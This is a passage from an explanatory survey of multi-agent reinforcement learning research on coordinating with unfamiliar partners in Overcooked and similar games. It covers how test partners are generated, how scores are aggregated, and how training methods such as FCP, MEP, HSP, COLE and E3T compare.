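For comparison, Wang and colleagues also selected partners by how varied the partners' own behaviour was. The companions of those partners were less varied, as expected, because this method was not designed to vary them. Selection by best response also produced partners whose own behaviour was more varied, for example because they put things down on the counters more often. For each chosen partner, the toolkit then adds a checkpoint that scores about half as much with the companion. Most kitchens end up with 20 test partners, and two have 30.

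### Training partners to be incompatible

ZSC-Eval makes many partners and then looks for differences. Other methods build the differences into training. The first is called BRDiv, and despite the name it does not use the determinant. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues train several partners together with a best response to each, and try every partner with every best response. Let C_ij be the return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j. Training then maximises

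BRDiv = Σ C_ii + Σ (C_ii − C_ij) + Σ (C_ii − C_ji),

where the last two sums run over all pairs of different partners. The score is high when each partner does well with its own best response and badly with everyone else's. In the corridor, a partner that keeps left and one that keeps right score 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Two that both keep left score only 2, because their best responses are interchangeable.

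In a grid game with four rewarding corners, BRDiv produced four teammates that each headed for a different corner. Across training runs from all the methods compared, the BRDiv score of an agent's training partners correlated with how well the agent later did with hand-written partners it hadn't trained with, at about 0.77 in this game and 0.80 in Level-Based Foraging. However, BRDiv partners are nearly all skilled, and agents trained with them did worse when an unfamiliar partner played poorly. A test suite made only of BRDiv partners would likewise include few weak players.

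BRDiv can also prefer the wrong partners. Rahman, Cui and Stone show this with another version of the corner game, in which players earn the following amounts depending on where each one goes:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A good set of four partners has one for each corner, since each corner calls for a different best response. This set scores 156 by the formula above, while a set with two partners that go to A and two that go to B scores 200, even though half of them are duplicates. Partners that go to C and D lower the score because they cooperate too well with those that go to A and B.

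The paper's remedy, LBRDiv, replaces the fixed formula with a requirement that each partner do better with its own best response than with any other in the set, and that each best response do better with its own partner than with any other, by at least a small margin. The duplicates break this rule because they tie, while the four corners satisfy it because 8 is more than 6. Within that limit, LBRDiv maximises how well each partner does with its own best response. It aims to approach what the paper calls a *minimum coverage set*, a set that includes a best response to every possible partner and stops doing so if any member is removed. In this corner game, LBRDiv was the only method tested that found all four corners. In Level-Based Foraging with three pieces of food, which players can collect in six orders, it found five orders in three of its four runs and four in the other.

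*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduces CoMeDi, which adds partners one at a time. Each new partner learns to do well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partner it works best with. Two cooks who split the work in the same way but walk different routes can swap teammates without loss, so CoMeDi's training objective doesn't favor keeping both.

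### Partners that sabotage the game

All these methods reward a partner for failing with outsiders, and the easiest way to fail is on purpose. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that begins by putting a plate in an odd place. A teammate from its own training run picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook treats its teammate as an outsider and stops cooperating. They call this signal a *handshake*. It barely lowers the self-play score, and it makes two nearly identical ways of cooking look completely incompatible.

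Lauffer and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in Cramped Room. Partners from a basic adversarial method scored 240 with their intended teammates and 1.25 with others. CoMeDi partners scored 220 and 2. Videos showed the supposedly incompatible cooks blocking the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve soup. Such a partner spoils a benchmark because the result depends on whether the agent happens to use a secret signal. Dividing by the best response's return does not help, since the best response uses the signal and scores well.

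The proposed remedies all try to remove the benefit of sabotage while keeping real incompatibility. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) look for partners that are varied, strong and reasonable. Reasonable partners, among other things, don't sabotage the game and do only gradually worse with strangers. Their method, ADVERSITY, relies on Hanabi's hidden cards. As Sarkar and colleagues explain it, the method takes what a player has seen in a game with a stranger and constructs a version with different hidden cards, in which the same events could have happened with a normal teammate. The player cannot tell which version is true, so it has no cue for when to start playing unplayable cards. This does not work in Overcooked, because both cooks see everything and there is no hidden information to change.

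CoMeDi's own solution is *mixed-play*. For a random length of time, the program mixes actions from games with a normal teammate and games with an outsider. It then switches to a normal teammate without warning, and the partner earns points for cooperating from then on. A cook that gives up when its plate doesn't move now loses points whenever a normal teammate takes over.

Sarkar and colleagues varied the weight on mixed-play in a game where two players move along a line of five spots and score by landing on the same one. A player who steps off the line ends the game with a large penalty. With no mixed-play, the second partner they trained stepped off in 16% of games with the first. A weight of 0.25 stopped this, and a weight of 0.5 also gave perfect self-play scores. At a weight of 1, the second partner began to copy the first, following the same path in 24% of games. Researchers therefore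 have to find the right weight by trial, and the blocked plate dispenser shows that mixed-play does not always work.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require each partner to be a best response to at least one possible teammate. Blocking the dispenser is not a best response to any teammate, so this rules out the blockers. To enforce the requirement, they train each partner with its own companion, the *manipulator*. The partner tries to earn as much reward as it can with its manipulator, while the manipulator varies its play to steer the partner towards habits that fail with others. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

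With this change, partners in Cramped Room scored 240 both with their intended teammates and with others. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen contains very little real diversity, but their own attack on a self-play agent there shows that incompatible habits do exist. The attack found a partner that walks anticlockwise, a sensible habit, and the agent's score fell from 240 to 4.6 because it relied on its partner going clockwise. The high scores may instead mean that partners trained in this way learn to adapt to each other.

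Rahman, Cui and Stone argue that a method should be able to generate saboteurs because real teammates may behave that way. This is a fair reason to include partners that sometimes give up or get in the way, but a weaker reason to include partners that cooperate only after a secret signal, since that behavior is a product of the training method and unlikely in real teammates.

### Searching for an agent's weaknesses

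A partner can also be built around one particular agent. GOAT, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, searches a model of existing players for partners that an agent handles badly. ROTATE, from Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, trains a new partner each time and needs no records of play. It looks for a partner that maximises the agent's *cooperative regret*:

regret = (partner's return with its best response) − (partner's return with the agent).

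This is GOAT's regret, except that it uses the partner's best response instead of a copy of the partner, so it also doesn't reward partners that fail with everyone.

A partner could still raise the regret by sabotage, provided it cooperates with its best response. ROTATE therefore adds a bonus for how well the partner does with its best response, with a weight λ. In the simplest version, this guarantees that the partner's return with its best response is at least

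(λ · R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1),

where R_max is the highest return any partner could reach with its best response and R_min is the lowest return any partner could produce with the agent. If these are 200 and 0, a weight of 1 guarantees a return of at least 100, and a weight of 3 guarantees 150.

This guarantee covers only games that the partner plays with its best response from the start. Wang, Rahman and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The best-response teammate keeps away, so the robot looks competent. Any other teammate who steps too close even once can no longer cooperate with it. Lauffer and colleagues' condition does not exclude this robot either, because the robot may still be a best response to the teammate who keeps away.

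ROTATE's full version therefore also measures regret and competence starting from situations that arise when the partner plays with the agent. Once the robot has stopped, even the best teammate cannot earn anything, so stopping adds no regret from that point and reduces the robot's bonus. In a small game with a sabotage button, partners trained only on regret measured from the start of the game were almost certain to press it in over a third of situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did.

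Each time the search finds a new partner, the agent practises with all the partners found so far, and then the search starts again. Across six tasks (the five classic kitchens and Level-Based Foraging), agents trained this way had the highest average scores on all but Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook can do well alone. In Counter Circuit, a medium bonus for competence gave better results than a high one, so the most agreeable partners were not the best for training.

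ROTATE's partners are less suitable for a shared benchmark. Each one is built to exploit the weaknesses of a particular agent at a particular stage of training, so two agents would face different partners and their scores would not be comparable. A fixed set of ROTATE partners would avoid this problem, but it would be hardest for the agent it was built against.

### What hand-picked events leave out

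The main objection to ZSC-Eval is that its partners can only be as varied as its list of events, and people may differ in ways the list leaves out. In the ZSC-Eval paper, Wang and colleagues accept that choosing events takes care and thorough knowledge of the game, and that no list is likely to be complete. They reply that their partners behave in more varied ways than those in earlier tests, and that the resulting rankings agree closely with results from people. They also point out that writing a reward is much less work than writing a rule-based partner, and suggest that language models could eventually write the rewards.

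The event list for Overcooked includes moving but not the direction of movement, which cooks in Coordination Ring have to agree on. Random bonuses for onions and dishes may produce both clockwise and anticlockwise cooks, but only by accident. The selection step could then discard one of them. If the two cooks' companions fetch and serve equally often, the companions' event counts are the same, and the determinant treats the cooks as duplicates. BRDiv and CoMeDi would distinguish the two cooks, because they measure whether cooks succeed together.

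A separate problem is that test partners may resemble the partners an agent trained with, which could give it an advantage. Hidden-utility Self-Play, one of the training methods that ZSC-Eval compares, also makes its practice partners by rewarding events. Wang and colleagues restrict the rewards more tightly and select partners differently, but an agent trained by this method is still tested with a similar kind of partner. Wang, Rahman and colleagues saw signs of this advantage in their own experiments, where agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with test partners from ordinary reinforcement learning, which resembled their practice partners.

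*JaxAHT* spreads this risk by using a mixed set of test partners. The trained ones come from ordinary reinforcement learning, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi. The library also offers the last three as ways to train an agent, so anyone who trains with one of them should check whether the agent's advantage remains when the related test partners are left out.

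## How are results with many partners turned into a score?

A test with 20 partners gives each agent 20 average returns, which researchers usually combine into one number to rank the agents. The mean is the simplest choice, but a low mean can result from either a bad agent or weak partners.

Returns can differ widely between partners, even when each partner is paired with its best response. *CooT* (2025), which trains agents to adapt during play, takes its Overcooked partners from ZSC-Eval and lists these returns, which range from 0 to 220 in one kitchen. A return of 80 there matches the best response for one partner but is poor for several others.

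### Dividing by the best response

Wang and colleagues call their ratio of the agent's return to the best response's return *best-response proximity*, or BR-Prox:

BR-Prox(π) = Aggr over all partners i of J(π, πᵢ) / J(BR(πᵢ), πᵢ).

Here π is the agent under test, πᵢ is one of the partners, and Aggr combines the ratios, for example by taking their mean. A ratio of 1 means the agent did as well with that partner as any agent could.

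Suppose two agents each play with a strong partner and a weak one:

| | Strong partner (best possible 200) | Weak partner (best possible 40) | Average return | Mean proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 150 | 30 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 190 | 10 | 100 | 0.60 |

Agent B has the higher average return because it does very well with the strong partner, and most of the available points come from that pairing. Agent A has the higher proximity because it gets three quarters of the possible points with each partner.

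The ratio makes a point worth more with a weak partner than with a strong one. One extra soup, worth 20 points, adds 0.1 to the ratio with the strong partner but 0.5 with the weak one. This is reasonable if the aim is an agent that suits every partner, but B is still the better choice if the aim is only to deliver the most soup. The ratio also makes results with weak partners noisy, since a single lucky delivery can change them a lot. If a partner's best possible return is 0, the ratio is undefined and the evaluator has to leave that partner out.

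Unlike dividing, subtracting always gives the same ranking as the average return. Agent A falls short of the best response by 50 and 10 points, and agent B by 10 and 30, so B has the lower average regret (20 against 30). Wang, Rahman and colleagues show that the agent with the highest average return over a fixed set of partners also has the lowest average regret. *ConventionPlay* (2026) keeps the average return but adds a reference line at the average of what the partners could achieve, which would be 120 here. Readers can then see how much room is left for improvement, but B still comes first.

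Wang and colleagues split their Overcooked partners into a stronger and a weaker half and, by measuring proximity, found that agents came less close to the best response with the stronger half. This weakness is easy to miss in raw returns because a strong partner raises them.

### When the "best" response is not the best

Nobody can calculate exact best responses in a game as large as Overcooked, so researchers train an agent with one partner and treat its return as the best possible with that partner. *JaxAHT* trains an agent for 10 million steps with each partner. It then tests every trained agent with every partner and keeps the highest return for each partner, in case an agent trained with a different partner did better. It has exact best returns only for some hand-written partners in Level-Based Foraging, for which an ideal teammate could be programmed.

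When the developers later compared training methods, some agents trained with varied partners earned more with a test partner they had never met than its supposed best response did. No agent can beat a true best response, so the estimates were too low. The developers think these agents transferred skills learned with other partners, whereas an agent that starts from scratch with an awkward partner may never learn to work with it. The amount of practice may also matter, since the agents in the comparison trained for at least 30 million steps, three times as many as the supposed best responses.

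Underestimating the best possible return makes proximity too high. A return of 150 gives a proximity of 0.75 if the best possible return is estimated at 200, but 0.60 if the true figure is 250. Errors that differ between partners can also change the ranking. If the best possible return with the weak partner in the example were really 100 rather than 40, agents A and B would tie at 0.525.

Before calculating final scores, *JaxAHT* raised each estimate of the best return to the highest return observed. The true best may be higher, and whenever somebody finds a better response, the scores of all earlier agents fall. Proximity scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers divided by the same returns.

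### The middle half and the worst partners

Wang and colleagues combine the ratios with the *interquartile mean*, which is the average of the results that remain after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. They took this from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), a study of how researchers report results on collections of tasks such as Atari video games. A few very high scores can dominate the mean of such results. In one game, for example, two programs scored above 50 on a scale where an average human gets 1. The median avoids this problem, but a program could score zero in nearly half the games without changing it. The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median, and it varies less than the median from one set of training runs to the next.

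The interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, suits cooperation less well. Proximity rarely exceeds 1, so there are few unusually high scores to remove, and the lowest quarter contains the partners with whom the agent fails. Suppose agent C scores 0.8 with six partners and 0 with two others, while agent D scores 0.7 with all eight. The ordinary mean is 0.6 for C and 0.7 for D. The interquartile mean drops both of C's failures and ranks C higher, 0.8 to 0.7, although C is useless to a quarter of its partners. Wang and colleagues advise researchers to report the interquartile range as well, but that range also covers only the middle half of the scores.

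Researchers should therefore report results with the worst partners separately. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use two measures: the lowest return with any partner and the largest regret with any partner. They prefer the lowest return where a result below some level is unacceptable, as in surgery, and the largest regret where the aim is to avoid doing much worse than necessary. The two measures can rank agents differently. In the earlier example, agent A's lowest return is higher (30 against 10), but agent B's largest regret is smaller (30 against 50).

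A single worst result may also be bad luck. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *performance profile*, a curve that shows the share of results above each possible score. For agent C, the curve would start at 75%, which makes the failures obvious without depending on any single partner.

### How certain is the score?

If researchers retrain an agent with a new random seed, they get a somewhat different agent and a different score. Agarwal and colleagues recommend estimating this uncertainty with a *stratified bootstrap*. For each partner, a program draws at random from the recorded runs, with repeats allowed, until it has the original number of runs. It then recalculates the overall score. It repeats this process many times, and the range containing the middle 95% of these scores is the 95% *confidence interval*. If researchers could repeat the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such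 intervals would contain the true score. With only three runs, however, the intervals are too narrow.

Wang and colleagues' results in Google Research Football show how this affects a ranking. Self-play scored 0.20 (interval 0.14 to 0.24) and was clearly the worst of seven methods. The top five scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with intervals of 0.69 to 0.84 for the lowest and 0.75 to 0.89 for the highest. The test does not establish an order among these five, but the overlap does not prove that they are equal either. Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference between two methods instead.

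A large number of games can make a result look more certain than it is. In ZSC-Eval's Overcooked test, an agent usually plays 50 games with each of 20 partners, and Wang and colleagues repeat this for five seeds. That makes 5,000 games, but only five trained agents. The stratified bootstrap also keeps the set of partners fixed, so the interval reflects variation between training runs but not the choice of partners. A different 20 partners could give a score well outside it. The interval is also calculated as if the best-response returns were exact.

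### The gap between self-play and cross-play

Studies of zero-shot coordination often test agents with each other instead of with separate partners. Researchers train several agents with the same method but different seeds, then enter the returns of all pairs in a square grid. The average of the diagonal is the self-play score, and the average of the other cells is the cross-play score. In the corridor, the two scores differ by about 0.5.

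Hu and colleagues proposed cross-play as an easy way to estimate how well a training method might work with people. Researchers usually take a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores to mean that agents rely on arbitrary conventions, and a small gap to mean that they work as well with unfamiliar partners as with copies of themselves.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores means little unless the self-play score is high, because two agents that never serve a soup have no gap. A large gap may have nothing to do with conventions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most of the gap in the standard kitchens to situations that the agents had not met in training. A partner with different habits can lead an agent into such a situation even when there is no convention for them to disagree about.

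The average can also hide a pattern. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) describes agents that form clusters, coordinating almost perfectly within their own cluster and scoring close to zero outside it. The corridor is the simplest case. Every pair scores either 1 or 0, so an average of 0.5 would match no pair's score. Publishing the whole grid of scores makes such patterns visible.

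Cross-play between agents trained with the same method also reveals little about how well they work with agents trained with other methods. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) tested agents trained with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method for discouraging arbitrary choices between equivalent options. These agents did worse with each other than with their own copies, but cooperated surprisingly well with agents from an ordinary self-play method.

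Even in strict zero-shot coordination, agents trained from different seeds only stand in for agents from different laboratories, which would each write their own program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by building 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of network, and training eight agents with each. The agents played Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The researchers dropped 11 versions whose agents did badly even with copies of themselves. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 points with other agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions.

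This is good evidence that seeds are an adequate substitute for this method in this game. But one team wrote all the versions, so the test does not cover misunderstandings that could arise when separate teams work from the same description.

Wolski and colleagues also point out that researchers often mistakenly treat pairs that share an agent as independent, which makes the average look too certain. Eight agents form 28 pairs, but each agent belongs to seven of them, so one weak agent lowers seven results. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each agent in only one pair per version when they calculated confidence intervals.

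### Counting how much partners rely on each other

All these scores are based on the team's return, which does not show who did the work. For example, a person may make every soup while the agent just stays out of the way. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures *interdependence*, or how much each player's actions depend on the other's.

They describe each action by its preconditions and effects. For example, a player can pick up an onion from a counter only if one is there, and putting an onion on the counter meets that precondition. Two actions form an interdependence when one player's action supplies a precondition for the other player's action. The interdependence is *constructive* if the object ends up contributing to the goal, the giver does not get it back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before. An onion that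 one cook passes to the other and that ends up in a soup counts, but an onion passed back and forth does not.

The idea also applies outside kitchens. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Biswas and colleagues describe a rescue task in which a nurse needs 100 time steps to treat a victim in a burning room, but only 20 if a firefighter has put out the fire.

Thirty-six students were recruited for the main experiment, five of them for a pilot. Each person played 16 one-minute rounds with AI partners in two kitchens: Forced Coordination, which requires handovers, and Counter Circuit, where they are optional. Each agent was trained with one of four methods that use a varied population of simulated partners: Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP) and Cooperative Open-Ended Learning (COLE). The table gives averages for teams of one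 person and one agent. "Ignored" is the share of the person's attempted handovers that the agent did not take up.

| Kitchen | Agent | Reward | Constructive interdependencies | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
| | MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| | HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| | FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Forced Coordination | COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| | MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
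| | HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| | FCP | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Reward and constructive interdependence correlated strongly in Forced Coordination (0.81) but weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that teams can earn high rewards with little real cooperation where players can work alone. However, only some teams earned high rewards. When paired with copies of themselves, the same agents earned 60 to 120 points in Counter Circuit.

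The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is also largely due to the kitchen's layout. Three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup, and at the usual 20 points per soup, the figures in the table work out to almost exactly four handovers per soup. The results in Counter Circuit are more informative because they show a difference that the reward alone does not. When COLE and HSP played there with their own copies, both pairs earned 120 points, but the COLE pair had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair only 1.8.

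The HSP pair worked mostly separately and earned just as much, so low interdependence may be a sensible way to divide the work. Biswas and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for constructive interdependence to the training reward of three of the methods. The agents then relied on each other more, while their task reward stayed about the same. The paper presents this as a success because cooperation increased without lowering the reward, but the extra handovers apparently didn't raise it either. The study includes no teams of two people, so we don't know how often human cooks would pass each other onions in this kitchen.

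The measure can also miss cooperation, because in these kitchens it counts only objects that pass between players. A cook who steps aside in a narrow aisle gets no credit.

Ignored handovers are a better sign of trouble, because a person who puts an onion on the counter for a partner has wasted effort if the partner fetches another. This figure still needs some caution, because any onion on the counter can count as an attempt, including one that a player put down only to free their hands. In the preprint, people also rated their partners as slightly responsive on average in Counter Circuit, at 3.33 out of 5, despite the high rates in the table.

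The clearest evidence of a fault comes from a scripted cook in Counter Circuit that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner. The HSP and FCP agents accepted none of these handovers, and their teams earned no reward. The COLE team earned 36 points with an average of 0.6 constructive interdependencies, compared with about 4.4 under full cooperation. Working separately is inefficient with a partner like this, and an agent that cannot change its approach fails as a teammate.

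## Which training methods work with unfamiliar partners in the cooking game?

Agents trained in self-play usually do badly with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked. Since 2019, researchers have tried to fix this mainly by changing the partners an agent trains with. The best-known methods date from 2019 to 2023. Newer agents have beaten them, but researchers still use them as baselines and reuse parts of them in new methods.

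### Practising with a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues tested agents with their human proxy, the clone they had held back from training. Some had practised in self-play. Others came from population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another. At regular intervals, a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaced the worst. The rest had practised with the other clone.

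Agents from self-play and population-based training scored very well with their training partners but far worse with the proxy. They struggled even to match a plain clone in the same role, although a clone only imitates people and does not try to score. Agents that had practised with a clone did much better.

A low score with the proxy might only mean that the proxy is a poor cook. To check this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy and used its score as a "gold standard", an estimate of the best possible result with that partner. The gold standard was lower than what two self-play agents scored together, because the proxy makes mistakes that no teammate can undo. But self-play agents paired with the proxy scored far below even the gold standard, so the proxy's mistakes explain only part of their loss. Agents that had practised with the other clone came closer, but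 still lost some points because the two clones behave differently.

Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often learned to let it do all the cooking. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

The agents' habits explain much of the difference. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. They waited for their partner to deliver a soup from it while the partner was filling the bottom one. Agents that had practised with a clone used both pots.

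A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so its teammate meets more situations in training. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether this, rather than the clone's resemblance to a person, explained the benefit of training with one. They thought this unlikely because population-based training should also expose agents to more situations, yet it did not help. A planning program, which can work out a move from any situation, also did badly with the proxy. But three agents that train together may end up playing alike, so population-based training was a weak test of the idea. They accepted that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and later results supported this.

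### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which needs no human games in training. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random seed, and kept three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, a version that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. They then trained a new agent with all 96 checkpoints as partners.

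The seeds are meant to give the partners different conventions, and the checkpoints to give them different levels of skill. The 96 partners no longer learn, so the new agent must do all the adapting, using a memory of the game so far.

Strouse and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a 540-step game, across versions of the five classic kitchens.

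| Test partner | Full method | Finished agents only | Finished agents with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier checkpoints, deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half. Varying the design of the partners' networks recovered some of that loss, but it added nothing when the checkpoints were present. The full method had practised with untrained partners, so its result with untrained agents overstates how well it works with unfamiliar partners. The human proxy is a fairer test. Strouse and colleagues observed that people spend much of a game standing still, which expert self-play agents seldom do, so an agent that has practised only with experts is unprepared for it.

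More training partners helped up to a point. The new agent and the human proxy delivered 8.4 soups when the population had 4 self-play agents, 10.6 when it had 32, and only 10.8 when it had 128.

FCP also beat an agent that had practised with a clone, even when the test partner was another clone of the same group of players. Practice partners therefore need not be modelled on people. However, Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of this data for each clone, so the clone that the losing agent practised with was a rather poor model of people.

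### Making the partners differ on purpose

Different random seeds do not guarantee different habits. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore rewarded variety directly. In their method, MEP, each agent in the population practises with a copy of itself and receives

r − α · log π̄(a | s),

where r is the game's reward, π̄(a | s) is the average probability that the population gives to action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the bonus. An action that the population rarely takes earns a larger bonus.

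Over time, this raises the *entropy* of the population's average policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Suppose two cooks reach a junction. The entropy is 0 if both always turn left, and 0.69 if one always turns left and the other always turns right, since the average policy is then evenly split. But two identical cooks that each toss a coin also produce 0.69, so the bonus can reward random behaviour as well as real differences. Zhao and colleagues describe one cook in their population that throws an onion into a random spot.

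The second part of MEP decides how often the final agent practises with each partner. An agent that practises equally with everyone can raise its average score by doing very well with easy partners and neglecting the others, so MEP ranks the partners by difficulty and chooses harder ones more often. With five partners and probabilities proportional to rank, the hardest would appear in a third of the games and the easiest in a fifteenth.

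MEP scored higher with the human proxy than FCP, self-play and population-based training in all five kitchens, and removing either of its two parts lowered its scores. MEP used a population of 5, while FCP used 10. Zhao and colleagues present the smaller population as a sign of efficiency, but experiments by Strouse and colleagues suggest that FCP needs about 32 agents to perform at its best.

They also compared MEP with Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), which measures diversity across whole games instead of single actions. TrajeDi rewards a population when its agents produce different sequences of situations and actions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all agents produce the same games equally often and highest if no two agents ever produce the same game. Two cooks that act randomly with the same probabilities would therefore earn no diversity reward. The divergence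 is hard to estimate from a limited number of games, and TrajeDi scored lower than MEP with the human proxy.

The agents in all these populations still try to earn as much of the game's reward as possible. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) use a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show why this is a problem. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away, so every agent in an FCP population learned to make only onion soup. When a partner started a tomato soup, the final agent added onions to it, which made the soup worthless.

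Their method, Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP), creates practice partners with random preferences, such as a liking for tomatoes, and trains the final agent with a varied selection of them. ZSC-Eval later adapted this way of creating partners for its tests. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, HSP agents scored higher than the baselines when paired with learned human models, and their lead was larger with hand-written partners that had strong preferences.

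Yu and colleagues also prove that any fixed way of playing is a solution for some hidden reward. The proof allows any reward, but their program, like ZSC-Eval, uses only bonuses for listed events. The proof doesn't cover people who change habits during a game, since their way of playing isn't fixed.

Even training with a varied population does not guarantee that the final agent works well with every partner in it. Suppose an update raises the agent's return with one partner from 100 to 160 and lowers its return with another from 80 to 40. The average rises from 90 to 100, although the agent now does half as well with the second partner. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, call this "cooperative incompatibility" and try to correct it during training.

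COLE represents its population of strategies as a graph, where the line between two strategies records the return they get together. It uses these returns to calculate which strategies are hard to work with. One version uses the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's result among its members by contribution, and a simpler version uses average returns. COLE then trains a new strategy mainly with the difficult ones, adds it to the population and repeats the process. In the paper's tests, the Shapley version beat earlier methods both with unfamiliar agents and with a human proxy.

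### Training without a population

Populations are expensive because researchers have to train many agents just to obtain practice partners. In 2023, Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, replaced the population with a single partner that sometimes acts at random:

π_partner = ε · π_random + (1 − ε) · π_agent.

The agent trains with a copy of itself that chooses a random action with probability ε. If ε is 0.5 and there are six possible actions, the copy has a one in twelve chance of taking even an action that the agent would never choose. The copy otherwise plays as skillfully as the agent, and its random actions lead the pair into situations that would not come up in self-play.

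The method, called E3T, also trains a network to predict the partner's next action from its last five actions and the situations in which it took them. The agent receives this prediction along with its view of the kitchen. The table compares methods by the hours needed to train one agent for Cramped Room and by the average return with human proxies over the five kitchens.

| Method | Training hours | Return with human proxies |
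|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 65.8 |
| Population-based training | 2.7 | 66.8 |
| FCP | 7.6 | 71.7 |
| MEP | 17.9 | 89.7 |
| E3T | 1.9 | 114.1 |

E3T scored highest and took about a tenth of MEP's training time. In tests with other AI agents, the random actions and the prediction network each improved on self-play, and the two together did best on average. The random actions alone also helped in Google Research Football, where teams of separately trained self-play agents scored in 7% of attempts, compared with 49% for agents trained with random actions.

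Yan and colleagues set ε to 0 in Forced Coordination because serving a soup there takes a long series of handovers, which a partner that often acts at random rarely completes. They used 0.5 in the other kitchens. When they tried several values in Coordination Ring, 0.5 worked best with the human proxy, but 0.3 worked better with other AI agents. The results with the proxy may therefore slightly overstate how well E3T works.

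E3T's success supports the rival explanation that Carroll and colleagues doubted. Training with a partner that acts partly at random prepares an agent well for a clone of a person, even though that partner isn't modeled on people. However, the clone may be easier to prepare for than a real person, because clones also act somewhat randomly.

FCP barely beat self-play in this comparison, although in Strouse and colleagues' study it had beaten even an agent trained with a clone. A method's results evidently depend heavily on who implements it and how many partners they use.

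### Working out the partner's strategy during play

An agent prepared for many kinds of partner may still not know which kind it is playing with. Agents with memory may learn to infer this on their own. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, which infers the partner's type explicitly.

Li and colleagues first trained three populations of 12 agents each, one with FCP, one with MEP and one with rewards for particular behaviours, such as boiling rice or washing dishes. They included three checkpoints of each agent. They recorded games between all pairs and trained a variational autoencoder on them to turn a player's behaviour into a list of numbers, as GAMMA also does.

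A standard program then sorted the lists into clusters, each representing a type of partner. The final agent practised with partners generated from these clusters and encountered the difficult types more often. During practice, it received each partner's type and learned which actions to make more or less likely for that type. For example, it might learn to wash dishes when paired with a cook who fetches ingredients.

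In a real game nobody tells the agent the partner's type. TALENTS therefore gives each of its K types a weight and updates the weights after every action a that the partner takes:

1. It multiplies each weight by p(a)^η, where p(a) is the probability that this type would take that action and η sets the speed of learning. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It replaces each weight w with (1 − α) · w + α/K, which moves a small share α from the likely types to the unlikely ones.

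The agent then plays as it learned to play with the type that has the highest weight.

The second step, called *fixed share*, matters when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, η is 1, and each type takes its own typical action 80% of the time and the other type's action 20% of the time. After ten actions typical of type A, plain multiplication makes A about a million times as likely as B. If the partner then switches to B's strategy, the weights become equal only after ten more actions. With a share of 0.1, B's weight never falls below 0.05, and B takes the lead after two actions.

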